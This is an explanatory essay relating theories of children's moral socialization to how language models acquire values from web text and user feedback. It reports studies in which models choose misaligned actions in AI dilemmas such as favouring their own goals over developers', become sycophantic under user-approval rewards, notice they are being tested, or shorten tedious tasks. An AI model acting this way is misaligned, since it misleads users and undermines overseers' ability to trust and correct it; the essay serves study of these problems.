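# What theories of moral socialization predict about the values AI models absorb from unselected text and user feedback

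## What are moral socialization and uncurated interaction data?

Moral socialization is the process by which a learner comes to know, follow and hold the norms and values of the people around it. Psychologists have mostly studied it in children, sociologists in recruits and other newcomers, and criminologists in people who drift into groups that break the law. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also acquire something that looks like norms. They refuse some requests, lean to one side on some political questions, and flatter or contradict the people who write to them. These behaviors come partly from uncurated interaction data, meaning records of people talking and reacting that nobody chose for the values they express. Most of this data is web text, but in some systems it also includes users' reactions.

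In 1950, Alan Turing suggested that engineers might build a machine like a child's mind and then educate it. Researchers began testing the comparison with upbringing more recently. Theories that children take on whatever they meet most often, or whatever their friends laugh at, can be used to predict what a model should absorb from particular text or feedback. Experimenters can test these predictions by changing the text or feedback and training the model again from the start, which nobody can do with a child.

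### Socialization, internalization and compliance

In *Socializing Children*, Grusec and Davidov use "socialization" to mean how people come to act in line with their social group's beliefs, values and practices. The term covers both deliberate teaching and the example adults set unintentionally. Grusec and Davidov also stress that children construct values from their experiences instead of copying adults, and that children change adults too, for instance by nagging a parent to put the phone away while driving.

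A child can follow a norm without having internalized it, that is, adopted it as their own. A child who shares sweets only while a grandparent is in the room has complied, which means doing what the norm requires because of outside pressure or reward. If the child goes on sharing when nobody could find out, they have probably internalized the norm.

Leimgruber, Shaw and colleagues (2012), in *Young Children Are More Generous When Others Are Aware of Their Actions*, had five-year-olds decide whether a classmate would get one sticker or four, without giving up any stickers themselves. When the classmate could see both the child and the stickers, the children chose the generous option 67% of the time. When a screen blocked the classmate's view and the stickers were in opaque containers, they chose it 14% of the time, well below the 50% expected by chance. Only 32 children made the choices, and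 the researchers acknowledge that some may have thought the game was a competition. Still, anyone who saw only the first condition would have overestimated how generous the children were when unobserved.

The social psychologist Herbert Kelman placed a third process, identification, between compliance and internalization. In identification, a person accepts influence to maintain a relationship with someone or to be like them. Kelman (2006), in *Interests, Relationships, Identities*, restates this 1950s model and describes when each process affects behaviour. People act from compliance only when they are being watched, from identification when they have the relationship in mind, and from internalization whenever the value is relevant, though other values can still outweigh it.

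Kelman tested this in 1958 on Black college freshmen, who heard one of four recorded interviews about the Supreme Court's school segregation decision. One speaker seemed to control things the students wanted, one seemed attractive, one seemed credible, and one seemed none of these. The students then filled in three questionnaires, the first under the speaker's surveillance, the second with only a reminder of the speaker, and the third with neither. Attitude change showed only under surveillance when the speaker's power came from controlling resources, but on all three questionnaires when it came from credibility. The design suits models fairly well, because researchers can instil a norm in a model, remove the monitoring, and check whether the model still follows the norm.

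Child psychologists often use "compliance" broadly. *Parenting behaviors that shape child compliance*, a meta-analysis, uses it to mean doing what parents ask, whatever the reason, and then separates willing from coerced compliance. The narrower sense, in which the pressure or reward explains the conduct, is more useful for models. Internalization also comes in degrees. Grusec and Davidov describe a scale from self-determination theory that runs from acting out of fear of punishment, through avoiding guilt and acting on goals one personally values, to acting in ways that fit a whole system of beliefs about oneself.

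*Maternal Psychological Problems During Pregnancy and Child Externalizing Problems* reports a task in which parents told three-year-olds not to touch some attractive toys. Coders recorded "committed" compliance if a child took up the parent's wish wholeheartedly and needed no prompting, and "situational" compliance if the child needed regular reminders. The two are hard to tell apart even when the child can be observed directly, because coders have to judge the child's manner while the parent is there to prompt.

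### The stages of training, and where values get in

A language model processes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. Olmo 3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient worked example because Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published its data and intermediate versions in *Olmo 3*.

Pretraining comes first and is by far the largest stage. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token in a passage, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that actually came next more probable. Olmo 3 was trained this way on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. The resulting model, called a base model, continues a text with more of the same kind, whether it is a sermon or a rant.

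Midtraining keeps the same objective as pretraining but uses a smaller and usually better selected mix of data. Olmo 3's mix had 100 billion tokens, with a lot of mathematics, code and question-answering, and some instruction examples. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that "midtraining" has no standard definition and uses it for any phase between pretraining and posttraining.

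Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant. The first step is usually supervised fine-tuning, in which people or other models supply example answers and training makes those answers more probable given the request. The next step, preference optimization, uses pairs of answers in which one was judged better, and makes the better answer more probable relative to the worse one. Some methods first train a separate scoring model on such judgements, then train the assistant to produce answers that score highly. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's version, in which the model writes answers, the answers are scored using several reward signals, and an update makes highly rated answers more likely. The signals cover correctness, safety, agreement with OpenAI's published rules and whether users like the answer.

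Values can enter at each of these steps. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch and gave one of them extra synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behave well under temptation. Before post-training, the model given these documents picked the bad option in 9% of dilemmas, compared with 45% without them. After identical post-training, and with an instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest, the rates were still 9% and 34%.

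In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) studied only post-training and found that supervised fine-tuning caused most of the change in the model's values. They fine-tuned the same small Llama model on two popular datasets, neither of them built to teach values. Training on WildChat, a log of real conversations with chatbots, raised the probability of a neutral stance on immigration by 38 percentage points, while training on Alpaca, a synthetic set of tasks, raised the probability of a supportive stance by 15 points. Preference optimization on standard data then changed little, apparently because the better and worse answers in each pair differed mostly in style. When the researchers built pairs that took opposite stances, one common algorithm changed the model's stances considerably.

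Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similar result in 2026: versions of Gemini given only pretraining and supervised fine-tuning scored much like the released versions on safety tests. The team warns against extending this to other model families, and the comparison does not show how much pretraining contributed. So Bhatia and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning sets values and Tice and colleagues' finding that pretraining effects survive fine-tuning can both be true. The first study measured opinions on public controversies, while the second measured choices in AI dilemmas and was the only one of the two to vary the pretraining text.

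### Onlooker and participant

"Uncurated" text may still have been filtered. Olmo 3's developers removed duplicates from their web text, scored it for quality, sorted it into 24 topics and increased the share of science and software. One of their example weighting curves discards the bottom 40% by quality and repeats the top 5% seven times. These steps were meant to select for quality and topic rather than values, but they may well shift the balance of values by accident, since rants presumably score worse than textbooks.

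A model trained on web text is an onlooker. It predicts what one stranger wrote to another, and nobody in the thread reacts to anything the model did. If a forum post contains an insult and the next post rebukes it, the rebuke is more text to predict. It doesn't penalize the model for predicting the insult, so pretraining makes both more probable, each in its context.

User feedback consists of people's reactions to the model's own answers, which training turns into rewards or corrections. The simplest form is a thumbs-up rating. OpenAI added these ratings as a reward signal in an April 2025 update, which it soon withdrew because the model had become sycophantic, telling users what they wanted to hear. Unfiltered input from users had caused worse problems in 2016, when users got Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post racist messages.

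Written replies carry more information than a thumb. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, found a way to use them without any human labels. Suppose a user asks whether water is wet and wants only a yes or a no, the model adds a needless clause, and the user complains. The method runs the same model again on the same request, this time with the complaint attached as a hint, and compares the two probabilities of each token in the original answer:

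A = log [ π(token | conversation, user's reply) / π(token | conversation) ]

Here π is the probability that the model gives the token, given the part of the answer already written. A is negative if the user's reply makes a token less probable, and training then lowers that token's probability; if the reply makes the token more probable, training raises it. Training this way on about 50,000 interactions from WildChat raised one 8-billion-parameter model from 49.3 to 51.9 on AlpacaEval, a test of how often a judge prefers its answers. The benchmarks in that work cover helpfulness, instruction-following, reasoning and knowledge, so they leave open whether models absorb moral values in the same way.

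Which of the two kinds of data a record belongs to depends more on how training uses it than on where it came from. The answers in WildChat came from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, so the models that Kleine Buening and colleagues trained were learning from reactions to other models' conduct. Bhatia and colleagues used the same log as a source of answers to imitate, and did not use the users' reactions as a reward. Children also learn from reactions both to their own conduct and to other people's. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* describes infants who learn to give because giving earns them a hug, and others who learn it from watching another child give a toy and get a hug.

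A model that keeps learning while it talks with its users would be even more like a child among playmates. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) recommends this kind of training, but its experiments used a fixed set of real user conversations.

### What counts as a model's values

Experimenters cannot observe values directly, in people or in models, so they measure something they can count, such as the stances a model takes. Bhatia and colleagues asked each model 550 questions on 11 topics, collected five answers to each question, and had GPT-4o classify every answer as supporting, neutral or opposing. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these classifications and agreed with 92%.

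Another measure of a model's values is which option it picks in a dilemma. Tice and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 generate 4,174 scenarios from writings on AI safety, each with one aligned and one misaligned action, and counted how often the tested model chose the misaligned one. In a typical scenario, an AI must decide whether to make its successor loyal to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. Such tests are easy to run and repeat, but the model only names an action, and its choice has no consequences.

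The third is what a model does when given work. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) let twenty models from ten providers choose between tasks and then had them carry out the ones they chose. The models took the short version of a task more often when the task was tedious than when it was creative.

These measures can disagree. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025) compared models' stated values with the actions they selected in 132 scenarios, and *AI Revealed Preferences* describes the gap between them as substantial. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), ten models had almost identical value preferences across scenarios, but they did worse when told to act as a person who holds a given value than when asked which action best reflects that value, by up to 6.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

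Asking models about themselves may be the weakest method. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) used models' descriptions of their own behaviour to predict what they did. A model's own answers scored +0.24 on the measure of prediction, while other models' answers about themselves scored +0.35 for the same target. This is consistent with self-descriptions that reflect roughly how AI systems behave but contain little information about the individual model. The paper also cites studies in which stated preferences did predict behaviour in specific settings, so self-report has some value, but an experiment that relies on it alone deserves less weight.

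None of the three measures separates internalization from compliance unless researchers also vary surveillance, as Kelman did. A model may recognize that it is being tested, and the Google DeepMind team counted how often its models seemed to do so.

### The predictions

Theories of human moral socialization differ on which influences are decisive. In the table, "persona" means a consistent set of traits, values and style that a model can infer from text and adopt in its output.

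| What matters most | The claim about people | The prediction for a model |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of exposure | Differential association: people turn to crime when the definitions favourable to lawbreaking that they meet outweigh the unfavourable ones | The values most common in the training text become the model's values |
| Identification with a group | People adopt the norms of those they want to resemble or belong to | Examples tied to the model's own persona count for more than other examples |
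| Reward by peers | Deviancy training: peers' laughter and attention strengthen talk of rule-breaking | Training on users' approval strengthens whatever users applaud |
| Explanation of reasons | Induction: discipline works better when it explains why an act is wrong, above all by its effect on others | Norms taught with reasons carry over to new situations better than norms taught by reward and penalty |
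| Early experience | What children learn first shapes what they learn later | Values met early in training outlast values met late |
| Later correction | New surroundings can replace old norms, with effort and some relapse | Post-training changes conduct but leaves part of what the model absorbed earlier |

The developer may correspond to a child's caregiver, users to peers, and hostile web forums to a deviant peer group, but each of these hypotheses has an obvious weakness. Judith Rich Harris argued in 1995 that groups outside the family shape children more than parents do. Grusec and Davidov answer that parents are there from birth and can watch a child more continuously than anyone else. A developer can watch a model more closely than any parent watches a child, but it does most of its deliberate moral teaching late, after the model has trained on trillions of tokens written by strangers.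 Users can reward a model with approval as friends reward a teenager, but the developer decides how much that approval counts. A hostile forum may not be a peer group for a model at all, because the model has only read its posts and was never a member.

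## Does a learner take on the values it meets most often?

The simplest of these predictions is that a learner takes on the values it meets most often. In the 1930s and 1940s the American sociologist Edwin Sutherland argued that people learn crime much as they learn anything else, from the people they talk to. They learn techniques and, more importantly, what Sutherland called definitions, the attitudes and excuses that make breaking a law look acceptable or unacceptable. "The shop is insured" is a definition favourable to theft, and "somebody has to pay for that" is an unfavourable one. His theory, differential association, holds that the balance between favourable and unfavourable definitions determines whether a person breaks the law. A person's goals explain little on this account. KPU's *Learning Theories*, a chapter of an online criminology textbook, points out that the need to earn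 money can lead someone to sell drugs or to work in a shop.

Sutherland gave some encounters more weight than others. CSJMU's *Differential Association Theory Explanation Examples* (2023), a set of lecture notes, lists four weights. Frequency is how often a person meets an influence, duration is how long the contact lasts, priority is how early in life it starts, and intensity is the prestige of the people involved. An admired older brother would count for more than a neighbour the child sees just as often but doesn't admire. Psychology Fanatic's *Sutherland's Differential Association Theory* notes that Sutherland had reservations about priority. He also never gave a rule for combining the four weights. This makes the theory hard to refute, because a researcher who finds a law-abiding child in a high-crime neighbourhood can always suppose that some rare influence was intense enough to outweigh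 the others.

Three of the weights have a rough counterpart in pretraining that a researcher could measure. Frequency would be the number of documents that express a value, duration their length in tokens, and priority their position in the order of training. Intensity has no counterpart in the training objective, which weights every token equally, whether a Nobel laureate or a troll wrote it. If prestige matters to a model, it must be because the model has learned from the text itself what tends to accompany each source's words.

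Ronald Akers rebuilt Sutherland's theory as social learning theory. He kept association and definitions and added imitation and differential reinforcement, the balance of reward and punishment that follows an act. Pratt and colleagues pooled the research on all four in a 2010 meta-analysis. As KPU summarizes it, deviant company had a moderately strong relation to crime, about as strong as that of poor self-control, which a rival theory treats as the main cause. Reinforcement had the weakest relation of the four. So in people, exposure is more strongly related to crime than reward is. Some of that gap may come from measurement, because a survey can count a teenager's delinquent friends much more easily than it can record how people reacted to what the teenager did.

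### Chosen company

A teenager who steals and has friends who steal may have learned it from them, or may have stolen first and then found friends who did the same. Criminologists call the first process peer influence and the second peer selection. Researchers cannot distinguish the two using a correlation measured at one moment.

Brewer, Saunders and colleagues (2020), in *Antisocial cognition as a mediator of the peer influence effect*, followed 683 British adolescents aged 11 to 17 for 18 months. All had entered a trial of family therapy because of serious antisocial behaviour. The researchers tested whether having delinquent friends at six months predicted approval of fighting and gangs at twelve months, and whether that approval predicted the adolescents' own antisocial behaviour at eighteen months. They controlled for attitudes and behaviour at the start.

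Delinquent friends had only a very small effect on later behaviour through attitudes. An adolescent whose friends were one standard deviation more delinquent than average later scored 0.08 standard deviations higher on the attitudes, and each standard deviation increase in attitudes was associated with a 0.19 standard deviation increase in later behaviour. Multiplying these gives an effect of about 0.02. The total effect of delinquent friends on later behaviour, through attitudes and every other route, was 0.06, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

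The influence that did appear went through attitudes, as Sutherland would have expected. Its small size is harder to interpret because everyone in the sample was already in trouble, so we can learn little from the study about how an ordinary teenager gets into trouble. Only 370 participants had complete data, and the researchers estimated the missing values for the others. University roommates make a better test when the university assigns the rooms, because the students haven't chosen companions who were already similar to them. KPU lists roommate research among the evidence that people are influenced by the company they keep.

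A base model's developers choose the text it trains on, so if two models differ only in that text, selection by the learner cannot explain a difference in how they behave. Training experiments can therefore isolate the effect of exposure, which most studies of delinquent friends cannot do.

### What a 70% majority does

Suppose a learner meets a norm in 70% of cases and its opposite in the other 30%. Sutherland's account predicts that the learner will lean toward the majority, but not by how much. Models of cultural evolution are more exact. In the one Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson introduced, conformity means adopting the more common variant of a behaviour at a rate above its frequency. A learner who copies a person picked at random has a 70% chance of adopting the norm, so random copying does not count as conformity.

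Denton, Liberman and Feldman (2022), in *Polychotomous traits and evolution under conformity*, set out the standard version. Each newcomer observes three people picked at random and copies them if all three agree. If two of the three follow the norm, the newcomer adopts it with probability 2/3 + D/3, and if only one does, with probability 1/3 − D/3. D is the strength of the conformist pull. At zero the newcomer simply copies, above zero the majority gains, and below zero the minority does. If p is the share of people who follow the norm now and p' is the share among newcomers, adding up the cases gives

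p' = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)(2/3 + D/3) + 3p(1 − p)²(1/3 − D/3)

which simplifies to

p' = p + D p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

With p = 0.7 and D = 0.3, the added term is 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.4, or about 0.025, so the norm rises from 70% to about 72.5%. Each generation starts from a higher share than the last, and after ten generations the norm stands at about 95%. Denton and colleagues prove that with any positive D, everyone eventually adopts the variant that starts out most common, even if it starts without a majority. For example, a norm with 40% support and three rivals at 20% each rises to 41.4% after one generation at the same D.

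Researchers still dispute whether people learn this way. Denton and colleagues describe an experiment in which children judged which of two groups of dots was larger after seeing other people's answers. Older children tended to follow the majority, while young ones tended to go against it. In populations, researchers plot the chance of adopting a behaviour against how common it is and look for an S-shaped curve. Acerbi and colleagues argued that the same curve can appear when people prefer one variant or all copy the same few individuals. Smaldino and colleagues reran those simulations with different assumptions, and the curve mostly disappeared. A positive D therefore seems plausible for many people and tasks, but it is not universal.

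Pretraining has no such pull built into it. Take a question that documents in the corpus always follow with "yes" or "no", and with "yes" 70% of the time. If the model gives "yes" a probability of q, its average penalty is

L(q) = −0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q)

which is lowest at exactly q = 0.7. A model that leaned further toward "yes" would lose more on the documents that say "no" than it gained on the rest. The ideal text predictor is thus a plain copier with D = 0, and a real one only approximates it.

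The majority can still gain when people use the model. Programs that draw a model's answers token by token have a setting called temperature, T, which exaggerates the differences between probabilities when it is below 1 and evens them out when it is above 1. With two possible answers, the more common one comes out with probability

p(T) = p^(1/T) / [p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T)]

At a temperature of 0.5, a 70% norm rises to 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or about 84%. *Decoding the Dynamics of Cultural Change* (Kunst and Mesoudi, 2024) describes human conformity with a formula of the same form, which raises each trait's frequency to a power. A power of 2 is equivalent to a temperature of 0.5. The three-person model allows a smaller increase, raising a 70% norm only to 78.4% even with D at its upper limit of 1.

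Sampling at low temperature doesn't change the model's weights, so the model absorbs nothing new. But if developers trained a second model only on the first one's answers and sampled it at the same temperature, it would answer "yes" 97% of the time. This thought experiment covers only one-word answers. In longer answers, temperature acts on each token separately, and its effect on the view the whole answer expresses is harder to predict.

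A model predicts each token from the text before it, so the 70% is an average that may not hold for any particular prompt. The same question might get "yes" 95% of the time in a parish newsletter and 20% of the time on an anonymous forum, and a good predictor learns both figures. A value's overall share in the corpus may therefore matter less than its share in passages that resemble the situation in which the model is used. For a chatbot, those would include passages about AI systems.

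### Stories about AI

The experiment by Tice and colleagues comes close to testing this. They trained four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 500 billion tokens of web text and a further 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. The models differed only in their training text about AI. One got the ordinary mix. For another, the researchers used a blocklist to remove documents about AI and unfriendly descriptions of other intelligent non-humans, which made up about 9% of the web text. The other two got the ordinary mix with about 1% synthetic documents added. These documents described well-behaved AI systems for one model and AI systems that gave in to temptation for the other.

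The synthetic documents included news reports, research papers, lecture transcripts and film plots. The researchers generated them from 2,671 test dilemmas based on articles and podcasts about AI safety, with roughly 2,800 documents of each kind for every dilemma. Training on so many documents could prepare a model for those particular dilemmas, so the researchers generated none for another 1,503 test dilemmas, which were based on textbook chapters.

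These are the percentages of dilemmas in which each model chose the misaligned action, before and after all four went through identical post-training:

| Training text | Article dilemmas, before | Textbook dilemmas, before | Article dilemmas, after | Textbook dilemmas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mix | 45 | 40 | 35 | 29 |
| AI documents filtered out | 31 | 22 | 31 | 25 |
| Misaligned stories added | 51 | 40 | 27 | 19 |
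| Aligned stories added | 9 | 6 | 13 | 10 |

Before post-training, all the differences on the article dilemmas are in the direction an exposure theory predicts. Models made fewer bad choices when trained on less text about bad AI, slightly more when trained on more of it, and far fewer when trained on good examples. The drop from 40% to 6% on the textbook dilemmas is the most impressive result, because the model had seen no documents written for those dilemmas. The added misaligned stories made no difference on the textbook dilemmas.

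The sizes of the effects fit much less well. The same amount of text lowered the misaligned rate by 36 points when the stories were good and raised it by 6 when they were bad. The test may explain some of this difference. A model that picks at random between two options scores 50%, so 45% and 51% could both describe a model with little preference. Of the four models, the one trained on the ordinary mix was also the most easily swayed by which option came first. But the test can register higher rates, since adding misaligned stories only late in training pushed the rate well above 60%.

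Frequency explains the results even less well after post-training. The model trained on extra stories about treacherous AI chose the misaligned action 27% of the time, compared with 35% for the model trained on the ordinary mix. It also did better than the model whose text contained almost nothing about AI. It came second of the four models, although a ranking by the number of bad examples in their training text would have put it last. The order was the same when the researchers instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless.

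The model with aligned stories still ranked first, so part of what it learned in pretraining lasted. However, its rate on the article dilemmas rose from 9% to 13% after post-training. Tice and colleagues attribute this to the safety examples in post-training, which dealt mostly with users who ask for something harmful and hardly at all with AI systems that deceive or seek power. Post-training aimed at the same dilemmas might have narrowed or closed the gaps between the models.

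These results come from small models, far behind current ones, that only chose between two described actions. The researchers trained each version once, at an estimated cost of about $35,000 per run, so their error bars reflect different wordings of the questions, not different training runs. A gap of 36 points is very unlikely to be luck, but a gap of 6 or 8 points might be. The surprising second place might therefore be luck too, although the same ranking on the held-out dilemmas and under several instructions is some evidence that it is real.

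### The 4chan experiment

Tice and colleagues suggest that their odd result may have the same cause as an earlier one. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) deliberately trained small models on a mix of clean text from C4, a filtered web collection, and toxic text from 4chan, an anonymous forum. They kept the amount of clean text fixed and varied the share of 4chan posts from 0% to 25% of the total, in steps of five percentage points. They trained two models of about a billion parameters on each mix. To measure toxicity, they had the models continue 3,000 prompts from each of two standard sets, ToxiGen and Real Toxicity Prompts, and scored the results from 0 to 100 with an automatic tool.

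As Sutherland might have guessed, the base models produced more toxic output as the share of 4chan in their training text rose, up to 20%. On ToxiGen prompts, the model trained only on clean text scored 41 for toxicity, and the one trained on 10% 4chan text scored 50. On the other set of prompts, they scored 31 and 46.

Li and colleagues then tried to make the models less toxic, and the order reversed. Their main method was steering, which finds the direction in a model's internal activity that separates toxic from harmless text and pushes the activity the other way while the model writes. With weak steering, the clean model scored 36 on ToxiGen and the 10% model scored 16. Steered toxicity was lowest at around 10% 4chan. Beyond that it rose again, though it stayed below the clean model's. Ordinary post-training gave a similar curve, much shallower for supervised fine-tuning than for preference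 optimization:

| Share of 4chan text | ToxiGen, after fine-tuning | ToxiGen, after preference optimization | Real Toxicity Prompts, after preference optimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39 | 39 | 30 |
| 5% | 38 | 34 | 20 |
| 10% | 38 | 27 | 13 |
| 15% | 37 | 27 | 13 |
| 20% | 38 | 29 | 16 |

Why would reading more abuse make a model easier to clean up? The explanation that Li and colleagues offer starts from a shortage of room. A network represents concepts as directions in its internal space, and it has more concepts than dimensions, so some directions have to overlap. They measure the entanglement of a concept i by its worst overlap with any other concept j:

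E(i) = max |v(i) · v(j)|

Each v is a direction of length 1, so the measure is 0 when a concept is perpendicular to all the others and 1 when it lies along the same line as one of them. In a toy network with twelve patterns and four dimensions, a pattern that was rare in the training data was badly entangled. As the researchers made it more common, its entanglement fell toward the average for the other patterns. If toxicity is rare in the training text, its direction probably overlaps with those of unrelated concepts, and pushing against toxicity then disturbs them too.

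Results from the larger models gave some support to this. Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers to tell toxic from harmless statements, each using the activity of a single component of the network. The classifiers were more accurate in the model trained with 25% 4chan text than in the clean one. Accuracy rose by only about one percentage point on average, but more components yielded highly accurate classifiers, and steering uses those components. The side effects of steering were also consistent with this. Weak steering brought the model with 10% 4chan text down to 16 on ToxiGen and barely hurt its ability to predict ordinary text. The clean model needed strong steering to reach 20, and its predictions became noticeably worse.

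The study's most striking score, a 3 on ToxiGen for the 10% model under strong steering, deserves less weight because the steering also made the model much worse at predicting ordinary text. The models trained on more 4chan text were also trained on more text overall, up to 25.7 billion tokens against 20.1 billion, which may account for a little of the difference. Steering is also an outside pressure that has to be kept up. In the terms used for children, it produces compliance, and without it the 10% model was the more toxic of the two. The preference optimization results are better evidence that the model's own tendencies had changed, since it was not being steered while it generated text.

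Toxicity is also a narrow measure, because scoring tools detect insults and slurs, which a model can learn to avoid without changing its stance on anything. Still, the experiment separates knowing a norm from holding it, which Sutherland's balance of definitions treats as the same thing. The 4chan posts made the models more toxic but also gave them a clearer representation of toxicity, which later training could apparently use to make them less toxic.

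### Shielding and preparing

Parents face a similar choice when their children meet values that conflict with the family's. Padilla-Walker and Thompson (2005), in *Combating Conflicting Messages of Values*, gave 48 middle-class American parents eleven short stories in which their young teenager met such values, and asked what they would do. Some parents would shield the child from the influence (cocooning), with or without giving reasons. Others would prepare the child to deal with it (pre-arming), compromise, or defer to the child's own judgement. Cocooning with reasons and pre-arming were the most common answers, and parents used more controlling strategies for the values that mattered most to them.

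BYU News reports that in later interviews with 40 parents, pre-arming included discussing the influence in advance and even making fun of it.

The strategies have fairly close counterparts in training. Filtering the corpus corresponds to cocooning, and training on the ordinary mix corresponds to deference. The aligned stories resemble pre-arming, because many of them show an AI considering and rejecting the bad option, and explain why. On the article dilemmas, before post-training, pre-arming worked far better than cocooning, and cocooning worked better than deference. Tice and colleagues also combined filtering with aligned stories, which brought the misaligned rate down to 4%. After post-training, however, the combination did about as well as aligned stories alone, which suggests that with enough good examples, it mattered little whether the model had also read the bad ones.

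The evidence on children points the same way but is much weaker. According to The Daily Universe's *Proactive parenting combats harmful media, devotional speaker says*, a report of a talk by Laura Padilla-Walker, children whose parents used pre-arming, or gave reasons when they shielded or deferred, had more empathy and self-regulation than children whose parents simply deferred. Where mothers did so, the children were also less delinquent. These are correlations, and selection is again a problem because parents may choose their strategy to suit the child. *Proactive parenting practices during early adolescence* (Padilla-Walker, Christensen and Day, 2010) sorted the parents in 500 families into four groups by the strategies they combined, and the groups differed in how empathetic and how troublesome the children were. Such differences could arise because parents find it easier to explain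 things to a sensible, kind child and give up explaining to one who is already in trouble.

The 4chan experiment matches none of these strategies well. Nobody prepared the models for the posts or commented on them, and the benefit appeared only because the models were corrected later. The nearest human case would be a child who misbehaves for years and then responds unusually well to correction. The experiment does suggest a drawback to pure shielding, though. A learner that has rarely encountered a vice may be slow to recognize it, and so may whoever later tries to train it out.

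### Counting the right examples

No single way of counting the AI documents in Tice and colleagues' corpora lets frequency explain the behavior of both models trained on synthetic stories. Most of the AI documents in ordinary web text are presumably about products, research and films, and very few show an AI deciding whether to betray its developers. If only documents of that kind count, the synthetic stories made up nearly all the relevant text for both models. The model given thousands of good examples per dilemma chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, which is about what simple copying would produce. But copying would also produce a rate of around 90% in the model given misaligned stories, and that model's rate was 51%.

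Another of their experiments kept the message roughly the same but changed the kind of text. They took public-domain fiction, such as *Huckleberry Finn*, rewrote it to give the hero a kind and loyal AI companion, and added about 880 million tokens of these stories during midtraining. The stories reduced misaligned choices much less than the documents about AI systems in high-stakes dilemmas did, even though the models in the main midtraining comparison saw only about 500 million tokens of those documents. Tice and colleagues suspect that too much of a novel's text is plot and scenery, or that a small model cannot apply a lesson from such a story to a very different situation, such as a decision about its own successor.

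So frequency alone does not predict what a model absorbs. It gives the right direction for a base model when researchers count examples that resemble the situation they test, but it can give the wrong order after post-training. Sutherland's theory included three other weights to explain why a few encounters can outweigh many. The fiction result points to a factor missing from all four, which is whether an example is relevant to the behavior the model is predicting. The loyal companion on the raft was called an AI, but its conduct may have had little effect on how the model predicted an AI assistant would act.

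## Does it matter whose example it is?

In experiments, children have copied some adults more than others, believed people who had been right before, and followed the customs of the group they thought they belonged to. If language models do something similar, it might explain why Tice and colleagues found that stories about a loyal AI companion had little effect, while documents about AI systems deciding whether to betray their developers had a large one.

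### Adults, informants and groups

In 1961 the psychologist Albert Bandura, with Dorothea and Sheila Ross, had some nursery school children watch an adult attack an inflatable doll. Vaninetti (2023), in *Bandura, Ross, & Ross (1961) Critique*, reports a sample of 72 children aged 37 to 69 months, in three groups of 24. One group saw the aggressive adult, one saw a calm adult, and one saw no adult. Each child could later play with a doll in another room, without the adult. The children who had seen the attack were more aggressive, and often repeated the adult's exact blows and phrases.

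Boys copied men the most, according to Simply Psychology's *Bandura's Bobo Doll Experiment on Social Learning*. Their average score for copied physical attacks was 25.8 after watching a man and 12.4 after watching a woman. Girls copied physical attacks about equally from both, but they copied aggressive remarks far more from a woman than from a man (13.7 against 2.0). Each average comes from only six children, so the exact figures mean little, but the pattern does suggest that resemblance matters, and that it matters more for some behaviors than for others.

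In a 1965 experiment, Bandura showed children a film in which the adult received a reward, a punishment, or neither for attacking the doll. According to Macmillan's *The Classic Bobo Doll Experiment*, a textbook page, the children who saw the punishment were much less likely to imitate the attack. When the experimenter then offered the children rewards for doing what they had seen, they showed that they had learned more than they had first imitated, according to a chart from Macmillan. Seeing the adult punished had mostly affected whether the children imitated the attack, rather than whether they learned how to do it.

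Children are also selective about whom to believe. Koenig, Clément and Harris (2004) had preschoolers watch two people name familiar objects, one correctly and one incorrectly. The two then gave different names for an object the children had never seen, and the children tended to accept the name from the person who had been right. Pasquini and colleagues (2007) varied the error rates. Four-year-olds preferred the more accurate person in every condition, even when one was right 75% of the time and the other 25%. Three-year-olds did so only when one of the two had made no mistakes, so they may have distrusted anyone who made even one.

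Guan (2026), in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, reviews this research and adds a qualification from Koenig and Jaswal that children generalize incompetence more freely than expertise. Children don't give a dog expert extra trust on other subjects, but they may lose trust more widely in someone who gets dogs wrong. These studies concern facts, mostly the names of things, and don't settle whether a child would also take moral guidance from someone who names objects correctly.

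Judith Rich Harris (not the Harris of the naming study) thought it mattered most which group children class themselves with. In her group socialization theory, a girl who thinks of herself as one of the eight-year-old girls takes on that group's norms and exaggerates its differences from the boys or the teachers. She doesn't have to like the other members, or even know them well. Harris pointed to twin and adoption studies, in which growing up in the same home explained little of the variation in adult personality, often less than a tenth. She also noted that immigrants' children usually end up with their playmates' accent rather than their parents'.

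Harris also used a 1954 summer camp experiment by Muzafer Sherif and colleagues. They split 22 boys of about eleven, all from similar homes, into two groups and then had them compete. One group came to pride itself on toughness and swearing, while the other gave up swearing and prayed. The experiment illustrates her argument well, but it had only two groups, and the staff deliberately stirred up the rivalry. The twin studies don't isolate the effect of the peer group either. They show that the shared home explains little, but friends, teachers, illness and luck could all help explain the rest.

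### One character out of many

Each of these findings needs a counterpart in training before it predicts anything about a model. The reliable informant's counterpart is the easiest to find, because web text often carries signs of where it came from. Punishment of the adult has a rough counterpart in stories that end badly for the villain. Counterparts for resemblance and group membership are harder to find. A base model has no age or sex, and it can continue a sermon as readily as a rant, so it is unclear whom it would resemble.

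Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) suggest an answer in *The Persona Selection Model*, which they credit to many earlier writers. On their account, pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional people, and AI systems, because having a good idea of what someone is like makes it easier to predict what they will write next. Post-training then selects and refines one character, the Assistant, which answers users. The model is more like an author than any of the characters. On this view, the Assistant, rather than the model, can resemble someone or belong to a group.

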